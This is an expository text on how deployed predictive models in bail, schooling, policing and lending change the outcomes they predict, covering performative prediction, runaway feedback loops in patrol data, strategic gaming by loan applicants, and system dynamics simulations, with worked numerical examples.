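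There are still reasons to target by risk. A school may believe it owes most to the pupils who are worst off, even if it can do less for them. Effects are also harder to estimate than risks, because estimating them requires comparable pupils with and without the help. Wilder and Welle, in *Balancing Learning and Targeting in Predictive Allocation*, discuss ways for an agency to learn about effects while still treating people in need. If tutoring barely helps the high-risk pupils, the school should perhaps look for something that works better for them, rather than just give their places to other children.

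Past interventions can also distort the risk score. Suppose that half of the medium-risk pupils in the school's records had tutoring, and that 20 per cent of them dropped out, compared with 40 per cent of those without it. A model trained on these records will predict the average, 30 per cent. If the school then ends the tutoring, the prediction will be ten points too low. Koepke and Robinson used the term "zombie predictions" for the opposite error, in which a court keeps using a risk score that predates its reforms and so overestimates the risk of its defendants.

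### Interventions over predictions

In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) argue that courts should stop using machine learning to predict individual crime and instead use it to help find out what causes crime and what reduces it.

Their case is partly historical. Risk assessments of the 1920s were clinical evaluations meant to identify suitable treatment. In the 1970s, researchers replaced them with regression, a statistical method that weights each factor by how well it predicts the outcome, and relied on facts that no treatment can alter, such as age and criminal history. Later tools added "needs" that a programme might address, including unemployment and drug use, but they still used regression, which identifies factors that correlate with crime but may not cause it.

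In an example from Prins and Reich, intensive policing leads to more rearrests and also makes people resent the police. Resentment will therefore predict rearrest well, and a risk tool may list it as a need under the name "antisocial cognition". If a court sends people on a course that cures their resentment, the patrols and arrests will continue as before. A tool can also omit something that does cause arrests. If nearly everyone who enters the system is poor, poverty can't distinguish people who are rearrested from those who aren't, so it drops out of the model even if it causes most of the arrests.

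Barabas and colleagues extend the argument to bail, which other researchers had treated purely as a forecasting problem. A judge also chooses conditions of release, so she needs to know what would bring this defendant back to court. How much this limits the usefulness of prediction depends on what she can do. A defendant in jail cannot miss a hearing, so *Y*(1) is zero and detention prevents exactly the missed hearings that would otherwise occur. Targeting by risk then selects the same people as targeting by effect. Liu and colleagues compare such cases to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, an example from Kleinberg and others in which knowing whether it will rain is enough to decide.

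The equivalence disappears once the judge considers supervision or treatment, whose effects vary from person to person, or counts later harm. Barabas and colleagues cite research finding that high bail, which often keeps people in jail, increased long-term reoffending. Their argument is therefore strong against using a risk score to assign services and weaker against the narrow forecast, although they would reply that treating bail so narrowly is a choice.

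Barabas and colleagues also ask for evidence that mostly doesn't exist yet. A survey they cite found that only 16 per cent of the criminal justice interventions it covered had evidence from randomised experiments, and judges have to decide cases before the rest is available. Barabas and colleagues do think machine learning can help produce that evidence, because features that predict reoffending can suggest causes to test in experiments.

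### Some hard cases

A tool that judges use every day and that visibly changes what they do is an intervention in all three senses. Less clear cases are interventions in some senses but not others.

| Case | Setting a variable | Running a programme | An event in a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges receive a score and nobody reads it | An intervention on what judges receive, with no effect through their decisions | A programme that costs money and fails in delivery | No event, unless the paperwork displaced other work |
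| The model runs silently and nobody receives its scores | No intervention on the decision | A cost without a service, perhaps a trial run | Usually no event |
| The county changes the threshold | An intervention on the decision rule | A change in who is eligible | An event if, say, the jail fills up |
| Engineers retrain the model | An intervention for people whose recommendation changes | Maintenance, or a new version | Rarely an event, though small changes may add up |
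| The county withdraws the model | An intervention that sets the tool's availability back to zero | The end of the programme | An event if people had reorganised their work around it |

Producing a score can affect people even if nobody reads it. Caseworkers in many American cities assessed homeless people with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which took an hour and included many questions about stigmatised parts of a person's life. If nobody had looked at the scores, clients would still have had to answer the questions, and caseworkers would still have spent the hour asking them. An evaluator who looked only for changed decisions would then have found no effect.

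A silent run isn't a deployment as defined earlier, because no output reaches anyone who acts on it. In half of the Dane County cases the judge saw no score, so those cases were in effect a silent run. The trial could therefore measure the effect of showing the score, because any effect of gathering the data would have been present in both halves and cancelled out.

Moving a threshold can matter more than replacing the model. If a county lowers its cut-off for detention from a 60 to a 50 per cent risk, the score is as accurate as before, but everyone between the two figures now faces jail. The Kentucky law of 2011 was a similar intervention, since it changed what judges had to do at a given level of risk. Retraining the model leaves the threshold in place and affects the people whose scores cross it. Judges who had learned when to distrust the old version may also miss the new one's mistakes.

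Withdrawing a deployed system is the clearest case in which reversing a change doesn't restore earlier conditions. After evaluations found worse outcomes for some groups, the developer of the VI-SPDAT announced that cities should phase it out. But many cities had adopted it because the federal housing department required a standard assessment. As long as that requirement stands, a city that drops the tool has to replace it with another assessment and can't return to first come, first served.

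### One label for many practices

We can say that deploying a model has an effect only if "deploying the model" means something definite. The formal requirement, called consistency, is that the outcome we observe for a person who receives decision *d* is the potential outcome *Y*(*d*). *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* gives a medical version, in which the result of a patient's treatment should not depend on the choice of clinician, equipment or workflow. Otherwise the study compares different treatments under one name. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses the example of "starting breastfeeding", which has no single effect on a baby's weight at three months because it covers both mothers who stop within weeks and mothers who continue for months.

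Courts can deploy the same risk-scoring software in different ways. Suppose some courts print the score on the front page and release low-risk defendants by default, which cuts detention by ten percentage points. Others show the score only for defendants whom the prosecutor wants to jail, which raises detention by four points. If half the courts do each, detention falls by three points on average. If nine in ten do the second, it rises by 2.6 points. Each average is correct for its mix of courts, but neither is the effect of the tool, and relying on either would mislead a new county about its own courts.

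The remedy is to describe the deployment more fully, including the model version, the threshold, what the judge sees and when, and what happens if she disagrees. More detail could always be added, even the font. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* offers a sensible stopping point: versions may differ as long as the differences don't meaningfully change the effect. But an evaluator often learns which differences matter only after comparing several courts.

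Pearl disputes that consistency is the problem. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl quotes Hernán and Taubman, who held that studies of body mass index and death violate consistency because exercise and surgery might produce the same index but different lifespans. Pearl answered on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015) that potential outcomes are always consistent as a matter of logic, and that the practical methods for bringing a condition about differ in their side effects. The dispute matters for body mass index because nobody can set the index directly. It matters less for software, because a county that buys a risk tool gets the side effects along with the score, so it has to specify the method of deployment on either view.

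### When the model and the institution change together

De Unánue and Sobrino conclude that there is "no clean separation between observation and intervention", a difficulty that a fuller description won't remove. They apply the idea of a complex adaptive system to what they call the data product, which is the model together with its data, its retraining and the people who act on its output. A prosecutor's office that ranks cases by score will interview more witnesses and analyse more evidence in the cases at the top, which makes those cases stronger. The score therefore helps produce the strength it was meant to detect, and the next model learns from the results the office records.

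This involves two problems. First, the office's records no longer show what happens to cases left alone. That problem is serious but familiar, and the office can solve much of it by recording what it did in each case and occasionally choosing cases at random for extra work. Second, the treatment itself keeps changing. The model in the third year exists only because of what prosecutors did in the first, so there may be no fixed treatment whose effect one could estimate.

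An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by redefining the treatment as a policy over time, such as "install the model, retrain it every year and let staff adapt". That policy can have a well-defined effect compared with never installing the model, even though the model changes. However, each office then counts as one observation instead of providing thousands of cases.

De Unánue and Sobrino also accept that deployed models can be evaluated. Their test is whether the model improves on existing practice, which makes sense only if someone can tell the model's contribution apart from everything else. To deal with constant change, they propose looking for a state in which predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them ("How a deployed model changes what it predicts" sets out the mathematics), and continuing to monitor and revise. This would help an office notice when its model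 is out of date. It helps less in deciding whether the model was worth having, because predictions can be both stable and harmful. For example, if a school neglects the pupils with poor scores, they may well drop out as predicted.

The event sense looks like a better fit, since Hawe and colleagues never assumed that an intervention stays the same while people use it. In *From intervention to interventional system*, Cambon, Terral and Alla (2019) go further and merge the intervention with its context, because the line between them is blurred. An evaluator who takes this view would follow the prosecutor's office over several years and record how lawyers come to divide their work, which witnesses they stop calling and who gains influence over the ranking. These records would show much of the mutual adjustment that a single before-and-after figure leaves out.

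But it still requires a comparison. To say that the tool changed the office's course, one has to know roughly where the office would have headed without it, and that alternative still can't be observed. Cambon and colleagues accept this when they recommend combining studies of mechanisms with randomised trials. In one of their examples, a trial of a smoking-cessation app measures whether people quit, and a further analysis examines which features of the app motivated them.

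The event sense also complicates the argument from deployment to adaptive response. If an intervention must alter the future course of a system, nobody can know on the day of installation that a deployment is one. The county has certainly intervened in the causal sense, but that alone gives no reason to expect anyone to adapt, as with the bank whose applicants know nothing about its model. The event sense does give a reason to expect adaptation, but only for tools that turn out to have changed how the court works.

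## How a deployed model changes what it predicts

A forecast about people, unlike one about the weather, can change what it predicts. Social scientists studied this problem for decades before anyone raised it about machine learning, and they worked out much of the mathematics.

### Forecasts that people hear

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because businesses and investors would act on any authoritative forecast and so change the economy it described. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, a sound bank fails because its depositors believe a false rumour that it is failing and all withdraw their money at once.

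Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives the example of a model that uses the number of books in a home to predict a student's success. Once families find out, they buy books, and the number no longer predicts success well. The economist Robert Lucas made a broader criticism in 1976. Past data show how people behaved under past policies, but people who expect a new policy will behave differently, so a pattern in the old data may disappear once a government relies on it. This can happen without any cheating, as when drivers all follow a navigation app onto the same quiet road and make it slow.

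A public forecast can be right even if people react to it, as long as they respond continuously, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, proved this in 1954. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the proof. Let *p* be a published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, and *R*(*p*) the share the candidate then gets. At *p* = 0, the result can't be lower than the forecast, so *R*(*p*) − *p* is zero or more. At *p* = 1, the result can't be higher, so *R*(*p*) − *p* is zero or less. A continuous quantity can't cross from one side of zero to the other without passing through zero, so *R*(*p*) = *p* for at least one forecast, which comes true after it is published.

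For instance, if voters favour the underdog, the response might be *R*(*p*) = 0.7 − 0.4*p*. Publishing a forecast of 70 per cent then produces a result of 42 per cent, but publishing a forecast of 50 per cent produces a result of 50 per cent.

The proof fails when the response jumps. If a road jams whenever the published chance of a jam is below 50 per cent, and stays clear otherwise, no single forecast is right. But a forecaster who tosses a coin each day between publishing 49 and 50 per cent will see jams on about half the days, which is very close to the average forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that randomised forecasts of this kind exist for any response, however abrupt, as long as the forecast affects only the outcome and not the features. A computer can often find them about as easily as it can solve an ordinary prediction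 problem. Morgenstern was therefore wrong about what is possible. But Perdomo also proves that a forecast can pass every such test and still have the largest error of any forecast available, which the lending example below helps explain.

### Five loops and a strategic response

A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to its start. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions and sorts the loops into five types by what the decision changes. A bank's lending can involve all five.

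- In a sampling loop, the decision changes who turns up. If the bank refuses most applicants from one neighbourhood, their neighbours stop applying.
- In an individual loop, it changes the person. Someone who can't borrow for a van loses the delivery work that would have made them a safer borrower.
- In a feature loop, it changes what the bank sees of the person. A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score, even if the borrower is no more reliable than before.
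- In a model loop, it changes the records from which the next model learns. The bank finds out about repayment only from the people it approved.
- In an outcome loop, it changes the outcome itself. A high interest rate, charged because the model predicted default, makes default more likely.

People may also respond strategically, by changing something to get a better decision. Pagan and colleagues treat this as a variant of the individual and feature loops. For example, a loan applicant might open several credit lines to raise their score, which changes only a feature, or take a better-paid job, which changes their ability to repay.

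A remedy for one feedback loop may do nothing for another. A bank could fill the gap in its records by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants below the cut-off, but that wouldn't stop high interest rates from causing defaults. Feedback can also be helpful. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends content to 1,000 users from two groups. In one run, a sampling loop shrank one group from 504 users to 89. In another, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest in an item, but a feature loop gradually corrected the mistake.

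Predictions also differ in whether acting on them makes the predicted outcome more or less likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, illustrate this with two hospital models. One predicts death. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient because of a high score, the patient may die as predicted, which makes the prediction self-fulfilling. The other predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital. If staff follow up the high-risk patients and keep them well, the prediction is self-negating.

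A self-negating model, like the one behind the school districts' graduation scores, can look inaccurate because it is useful, while the harm a self-fulfilling model does can make it look more accurate. If the hospital retrains its model for predicting death on the resulting records, the model will overestimate the risk for similar patients.

### Police patrols and an urn

The model loop is the easiest to follow by hand. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a police department that sends officers wherever its records show the most crime. The paper represents those records as an urn of coloured balls, where each red ball is a recorded crime in district A and each black ball is one in district B. Every day the department draws a ball, sends its only officer to that district, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department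 adds another ball of the same colour, but any crime in the other district goes unrecorded that day.

Suppose two districts have equal crime and, for simplicity, an officer finds a crime every day. The urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first draw is red, sending the officer to A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of going back to A is two-thirds. After a second red draw, it is three-quarters. The chance that the officer spends all three days in the same district is 2 × (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4), or one-half. If a fair coin chose the district each day, it would be one-quarter.

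Over time, the share of patrols going to A settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. In half of such cities, one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols, even though both have the same amount of crime. A city that starts with hundreds of evenly balanced records would stay much closer to an even split.

If the crime rates differ, the outcome is no longer a matter of luck. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B. The department starts with 100 records from each and sends out 1,000 patrols a round, divided in proportion to the records. On average, this happens:

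| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B | B's share of all records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 50.8% |
| 2 | 492 | 508 | 49.2 | 55.9 | 51.4% |
| 3 | 486 | 514 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 51.9% |
| 4 | 481 | 519 | 48.1 | 57.1 | 52.3% |
| 5 | 477 | 523 | 47.7 | 57.5 | 52.7% |

B's true share of the crime is 11/21, or 52.4 per cent. Its share of the recorded crime rises past that figure because B has more crime per patrol and also gets more patrols, so the difference between the districts is counted twice. Ensign and colleagues prove that with these two rates the department will eventually send every patrol to B.

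The runaway can be very slow. If the averages in the table continue, B's share reaches 60 per cent after about 14,000 recorded crimes and 90 per cent only after more than three trillion. It becomes a practical worry when the gap between districts is wider, or when the software discards old records and so gives more weight to the recent, lopsided ones. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. The two districts had 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving all of them.

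Real departments also record crimes that residents report, and those reports don't depend on where the officers are. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, and residents report crime at the true rate, the formula in the paper gives B 53.6 per cent of the patrols in the 10-and-11 example, which is only about one percentage point too many. The severity of the loop therefore depends heavily on how much of the data comes from patrols.

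The correction is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, the department keeps only 10 per cent of the crimes found there and 90 per cent of those found in B. Out of 1,000 patrols, the 900 in A find 90 crimes, of which the department keeps 9. The 100 in B find 11, of which it keeps 9.9. The new records are then in the ratio 10 to 11, which matches the rates at which patrols find crime in the two areas. Survey statisticians do much the same when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample. The department needs to change only the data it feeds into the software. When Ensign and colleagues tried this on a version of PredPol, a commercial policing program, its predictions fluctuated widely around the correct share.

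The correction assumes that a patrol is equally good at finding crime in either district. If officers stop and search more people in B, the extra arrests will look like extra crime, and the correction will preserve the error. The urn also assumes that patrols don't deter anyone. If they do, sending officers to B lowers crime there, and the prediction becomes partly self-negating.

Nobody in the urn model adapts. The residents, the officers and the criminals behave in the same way on the last day as on the first. A deployed model can therefore go badly wrong through feedback in a society that isn't a complex adaptive system at all, so a runaway loop in police data would be no evidence for that premise. ("What field studies of deployed systems have measured" discusses whether such loops appear in practice.)

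### Performative prediction

A more general theory covers any way a model might change its own data. A performative prediction is one whose use changes the outcomes or data it is about. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that began this field, replaces that distribution with a distribution map, *D*(*θ*). The map gives the distribution of data that would result from deploying a model with parameters *θ*, the numbers that training adjusts.

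A loss, ℓ(*Z*; *θ*), measures how wrong the model is about a case *Z*. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

A model can now be the best in two senses. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it has produced, so that retraining would return the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model is judged on the data it would itself produce. The two definitions are equivalent when predictions don't affect the data.

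A bank's forecast of defaults can change how many borrowers default. Suppose a bank forecasts one default rate, *t*, for a group of similar applicants. The higher the forecast, the more interest it charges, and the more borrowers default, so that the true default rate is 0.2 + 0.5*t*. The first model learns from loans made at the ordinary interest rate, on which 20 per cent of borrowers defaulted, so it forecasts 0.2. The bank raises its interest rate accordingly, and 30 per cent default. The bank retrains the model, which now forecasts 0.3, and 35 per cent default. The next forecasts are 0.35, 0.375 and so on, approaching 0.4, where the forecast equals the resulting default rate (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4).

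The forecast of 0.4 is stable and true. Its loss is the average squared difference between the forecast and each outcome, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, which comes to 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. If the bank had instead forecast that nobody would default, it would have charged low rates, and 20 per cent of borrowers would have defaulted. That forecast would have been false, but it would have led to fewer defaults than the true one and had a lower loss, 0.2 × 1² = 0.20.

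Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain such results by separating learning, which fits a model to people as they currently behave, from steering, which changes their behavior. If a bank changes its forecast from 0.4 to 0, the forecast fits its present borrowers much worse, and its loss on them would rise from 0.24 to 0.40. But the change also alters how borrowers behave, which lowers the loss by 0.20, to 0.20. A conventional test on old records measures only the worse fit.

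Minimising performative risk and ignoring stability isn't a safe rule for the bank either, as small changes to the example show.

| True default rate | Stable forecast | Its loss | Forecast with the lowest loss | Default rate it produces | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.5*t* | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 0.2 + 0.6*t* | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 or 1 | 20% or 80% | 0.20 |
| 0.3 + 0.5*t* | 0.6 | 0.24 | 1 | 80% | 0.20 |

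In the second row, retraining leads the bank to forecast 0.5. This matches the actual default rate, since half the borrowers default, but it has a higher loss than any other forecast the bank could make. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves more generally that retraining can lead to the forecast with the highest loss. In the third row, the bank gets the lowest loss by forecasting that everyone will default and charging rates so high that 80 per cent of borrowers do.

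Squared loss is low when outcomes are easy to predict, and a group in which nearly everyone defaults is as easy to predict as one in which nearly everyone repays. So accuracy is a poor goal for a model that can affect the outcome, even if someone measures it correctly after deployment. The bank also has to decide which outcomes it wants and include that preference in the loss.

The bank can reduce defaults without publishing a false forecast. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* suggests making the forecast conditional on the interest rate. The bank could then truthfully forecast that 20 per cent of these applicants will default at the ordinary rate and 40 per cent at the higher one, and choose the rate separately. Both figures describe potential outcomes, so the bank can estimate them only if it has charged similar people different rates. If it has settled on a forecast of 40 per cent and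 charges everybody the higher rate, its records will match the forecast every year and contain no sign that the ordinary rate would have halved defaults. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

### When retraining settles down

Each round of retraining in the first bank halves the distance to 0.4, because raising the forecast by one point raises defaults by half a point. Perdomo and colleagues generalise this with three quantities. The sensitivity, *ε*, limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The strong convexity, *γ*, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The smoothness, *β*, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data change. If

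*ε* < *γ*/*β*,

then retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most *εβ*/*γ*. For the bank's squared loss, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the condition is that *ε* be less than 1. It is 0.5.

Self-negating predictions can also break the condition. If a school helps pupils with high scores so much that a forecast of *t* leads to a dropout rate of 0.8 − *t*, a forecast of 0.8 brings the rate down to zero. The retrained model then forecasts zero, the school stops helping, and 80 per cent of pupils drop out. Here *ε* is 1, and the forecasts alternate between 0.8 and zero forever. The school could avoid this by retraining more cautiously, or by continuing to forecast what would happen without help.

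Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the three assumptions is dropped. They also prove that every stable model lies within 2*Lε*/*γ* of every optimal one, where *L* is a limit on how quickly the loss changes with the data. This bound is small when the model has little influence. But for the first bank, it allows a distance of 0.5 between the stable and optimal forecasts, and the actual distance is 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

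### Applicants who game the model

So far the borrowers have only reacted to their interest rate. Strategic classification is the study of people who know something about the model and change their features to get a better result. In the standard version, a person with features *x* picks the new features *x*′ that maximize the benefit of having *x*′ minus the cost of changing from *x* to *x*′.

Suppose a bank approves everyone with a credit score of 600 or more. Approval is worth £1,000 to each applicant, and applicants can pay £20 a point for tricks that raise their scores without making them any safer to lend to. It is worth buying up to 50 points, so everyone who starts between 550 and 599 gets in. If the bank moves the cut-off to 650, only those who start at 600 or above will find it worth reaching, and the bank again approves exactly the people it wanted. But some of these good customers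 are worse off, because an applicant who starts at 600 now has to spend £1,000 on tricks to get a loan that used to require none.

A bank that anticipates the tricks and sets the best cut-off in advance is the leader in a Stackelberg game, where one side moves first and the other responds. Perdomo and colleagues show that the bank's best choice is the performatively optimal model, which makes strategic classification a special case of performative prediction. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that the two approaches start from different assumptions. Strategic classification specifies what people want, while performative prediction mostly assumes only that the data shift smoothly.

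To test whether retraining can keep up with gaming, Perdomo and colleagues ran a simulation using the records of 18,357 borrowers. The borrowers could alter three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, without affecting whether they defaulted. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to alter, but never settled when they were easy to alter. A slower form of retraining, which adjusts the model a little at a time, also converged in some runs, none of which met the condition that guarantees convergence, so the theorems' conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

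The experiment used real records but simulated how borrowers gamed the model. The simulated borrowers knew the model's parameters and calculated their best response exactly, which few loan applicants could do. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes a less demanding alternative, in which rejected applicants copy some features from other applicants at random.

### Memory, rivals and missing data

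Under the distribution map, deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever the bank did before. The theory doesn't specify how long this takes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* contrasts drivers, whose routes may settle within hours, with borrowers, who may take years to learn how a lending model works.

Later work replaces the map with a transition map, Tr(*θ*, *Q*), which gives the next period's data from the model and the present data, *Q*. In one simple version, only part of the population responds in each period. If half of the first bank's borrowers respond each year, and the bank retrains every year, the default rate goes from 20 per cent to 25, 28.75 and 31.6, still on its way to 40. An evaluator who stopped after a year would find an increase of five points, a quarter of the eventual effect. ("Simulating a deployment with stocks, flows and delays" presents another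 way to model such lags.)

The guarantees for retraining with a transition map require this kind of memory to fade. Small differences in the present data must shrink over time, so the bank reaches the same end point whatever its past. In a complex adaptive system, history is supposed to have permanent effects, and two courts with the same tool may never converge. The convergence results therefore apply where history doesn't have permanent effects, or where those effects don't matter much.

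Other extensions include several banks, which may compete for the same borrowers or have their own customers who also watch what the other banks do. Under some conditions, retraining by all the banks still leads to an equilibrium in which no bank would change its model given the data it sees, but under others the system becomes chaotic. A single bank also has less influence on borrowers who can easily go elsewhere, so *ε* depends partly on market power.

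The weakest part of the field is its evidence. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey from February 2026, found no work that had collected a distribution map from the real world. To collect one, an institution would have to deploy many different models on real people and wait for each response, which would be expensive and sometimes unethical. Most experiments instead take a real dataset and add an invented response. A few studies have used real data for the simpler case in which predictions affect only outcomes. The theory shows what follows if people respond in a given way, but researchers still need to find out whether people do respond that way.

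### What the formalism leaves out

The original theory compares models only with one another. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the effect of deploying a model rather than none can't be defined in that theory. For the first bank, forecasting zero isn't the same as having no model, because without one its loan officers would use their own judgement. Adding a case for no deployment easily fills the gap. But a county deciding whether to buy a risk tool first needs to compare using the tool with not using it, and theorems about retraining don't provide that comparison.

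The loss function also stays the same throughout, but using a score could change a court's idea of a good decision, as Selbst and colleagues feared with sentencing. A stable point calculated with the old loss would show that the model suited the court's earlier purpose, while one calculated with the new loss would be based on the new purpose. Neither would help anyone decide whether the court should have changed its purpose.

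The distribution map also does not capture changes in people's roles, but for a different reason. If a bank stops training its loan officers to interview applicants, after ten years it may have nobody who can assess a borrower without the model. This would matter a great deal if the software failed, but default rates could stay the same in the meantime. The map describes only applicants' features and outcomes, so it does not include the bank's lost ability.

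Institutions can change the map. If a legislature responds to the bank's high charges by capping interest rates, a forecast of 0.4 no longer leads to 40 per cent default, because the bank can't charge enough to cause it. The same model now produces different data, which the basic theory rules out. In the versions with memory, a modeller could include the cap in the system's state, but would have to anticipate it, and the bank's records from before the cap would contain no sign that a legislature might act.

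## Simulating a deployment with stocks, flows and delays

System dynamics is a method for simulating how a problem develops over time. The modeller describes the problem as quantities that build up or run down, connects them with feedback loops and delays, and has a computer calculate what follows. Martin and colleagues recommend it to designers of machine-learning systems who want to know what a deployment might do over many years. The simulation can include possibilities that are missing from past data. For example, someone who knows the lending business could include a legislature's cap on interest rates, even if a bank's old records contain no sign that this might happen.

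### Why sensible policies disappoint

The engineer Jay Forrester began developing system dynamics at MIT in 1956 and first used it on companies in trouble. He would ask managers what they were doing about a problem such as falling market share, then put their answers into a computer model. In many cases the policies they described were enough to cause the problem. Forrester (1971), in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, concluded that people usually understand their immediate surroundings and have good reasons for what they do, but can't work out what happens when everyone's decisions interact. If a remedy slowly makes a problem worse, the people in charge may not notice the connection and may apply more of the remedy.

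Forrester argues for using computers because they do this calculation reliably, working out the consequences of the assumptions a modeller states. They can't check whether those assumptions are true, and most of the later arguments about the method concern this limitation.

John Sterman of MIT popularised the term policy resistance for the tendency of a system to respond to a policy in ways that cancel its intended effect. Suppose a county uses a risk tool to release more defendants, emptying a third of its jail. Police officers who used to let minor offenders go because the jail was full start bringing them in, and after two years the jail is full again. Sterman, whom Martin and colleagues quote, argues that we call such results side effects only because we defined the problem too narrowly or stopped looking too soon.

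Feedback can also amplify a policy's intended effect, so finding a feedback loop in a particular court or bank is not enough to establish policy resistance.

In a 1999 essay, Donella Meadows, another system dynamicist, ranked twelve kinds of leverage points, the places in a system where a small change can have a large effect. She put numbers such as tax rates and standards at the bottom. Higher up, in ascending order, are delays, the strength of feedback loops, who receives what information, the rules, the goals, and the beliefs from which the goals arise. In a bail system, moving the cut-off for detention changes a number. Telling judges what happened to the people they released changes the flow of information, and abolishing money bail changes the rules.

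Meadows called her ranking of leverage points tentative and allowed exceptions, and a change of cut-off that fills the jail would be one. She also warned that people often push a leverage point in the wrong direction. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) applies that warning to the system dynamics field's enthusiasm for AI.

### Drawing the lending system

Modellers usually start with a causal loop diagram, in which arrows join causes to effects. A plus sign on an arrow means the two quantities move in the same direction, other things being equal, so a fall in the cause produces a fall in the effect. A minus sign means they move in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minus signs, or none, is reinforcing, and a loop with an odd number is balancing. Two short parallel lines across an arrow mark a delay.

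The lending example in Martin and colleagues has two feedback loops. In the reinforcing loop, borrowers who make payments raise their group's average credit score, which brings the group more loans and so more payments. In the balancing loop, borrowers who default lower the average score, which brings the group fewer loans and so fewer later defaults. The balancing loop can still do harm, because it limits defaults by shutting people out of credit.

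A causal loop diagram has no quantities in it, so nobody can calculate anything from it. For that, modellers draw a stock-and-flow diagram. A stock is something that accumulates, such as the number of people with a loan, and flows fill or drain it. If *S*₀ is the stock at the start, then at time *t* it is

*S*(*t*) = *S*₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (inflow − outflow) d*t*.

For the number of borrowers, *O*, the inflow is the rate at which people receive loans, *r*, and the outflows are the rates at which they pay off their loans, *p*, and default, *f*:

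*O*(*t*) = *O*₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (*r* − *p* − *f*) d*t*.

The payoff rate is *p* = *O* × *x*/*y*, where *x* is the probability that a borrower repays and *y* is the length of the loan in years. A bank with 1,000 borrowers, five-year loans and a repayment probability of 0.8 would have 160 people pay off their loans each year (1,000 × 0.8/5). If defaults follow the same pattern, another 40 people default each year, so the bank has to make 200 new loans a year to keep the stock at 1,000.

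Stocks cause delays even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose this bank deploys a model that lets it make 300 loans a year to equally reliable people. The stock of borrowers rises slowly towards 1,500, and defaults rise with it from 40 to 60 a year, but only about 42 borrowers default in the first year. A manager who judged the model after 12 months would see 50 per cent more lending and about 5 per cent more defaults, and might well decide to lend even more.

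### Two ways for a bank to lend more

Martin and colleagues imagine a bank that wants to raise its profits and make more credit available. A machine-learning system suggests either halving the credit score required for a loan or giving longer loans to borrowers with lower scores. The simulation runs for 20 years, and the bank makes its change in year 10.

Both changes raise the bank's cumulative profit by almost exactly the same amount. The simulation divides borrowers into two groups that differ only in their probability of paying off a loan, which is 0.8 in Group A and 0.6 in Group B. Both groups start with an average credit score of 550. When the bank halves its cut-off, Group A's average score rises and Group B's falls, so the gap between them widens. When the bank lengthens loans instead, both averages rise, and Group B's rises more, although a gap remains.

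A little arithmetic helps explain this. Suppose that a year of payments adds 10 points to a borrower's score and a default takes away 150. On a five-year loan, a member of Group B has a 40 per cent chance of defaulting at some point, or 8 per cent a year. The expected loss is 12 points a year, so the average borrower in Group B loses 2. The other figures follow in the same way:

| Average change in score per year | Five-year loans | Ten-year loans |
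|---|---|---|
| Group A (repays with probability 0.8) | +4 | +7 |
| Group B (repays with probability 0.6) | −2 | +4 |

With five-year loans, the reinforcing loop helps Group A, whose rising scores bring more loans and more chances to build credit. The same loop hurts Group B, whose falling scores bring fewer of both. Halving the cut-off brings in more borrowers from both groups but does not change the average borrower's prospects. Lengthening the loans spreads the same number of defaults over more years of payments, which is enough to turn Group B's loss into a gain. Because the bank ties loan length to the score, lengthening the loans also adds a balancing loop. When a group's score falls, its loans get longer, its defaults slow down and its score can recover.

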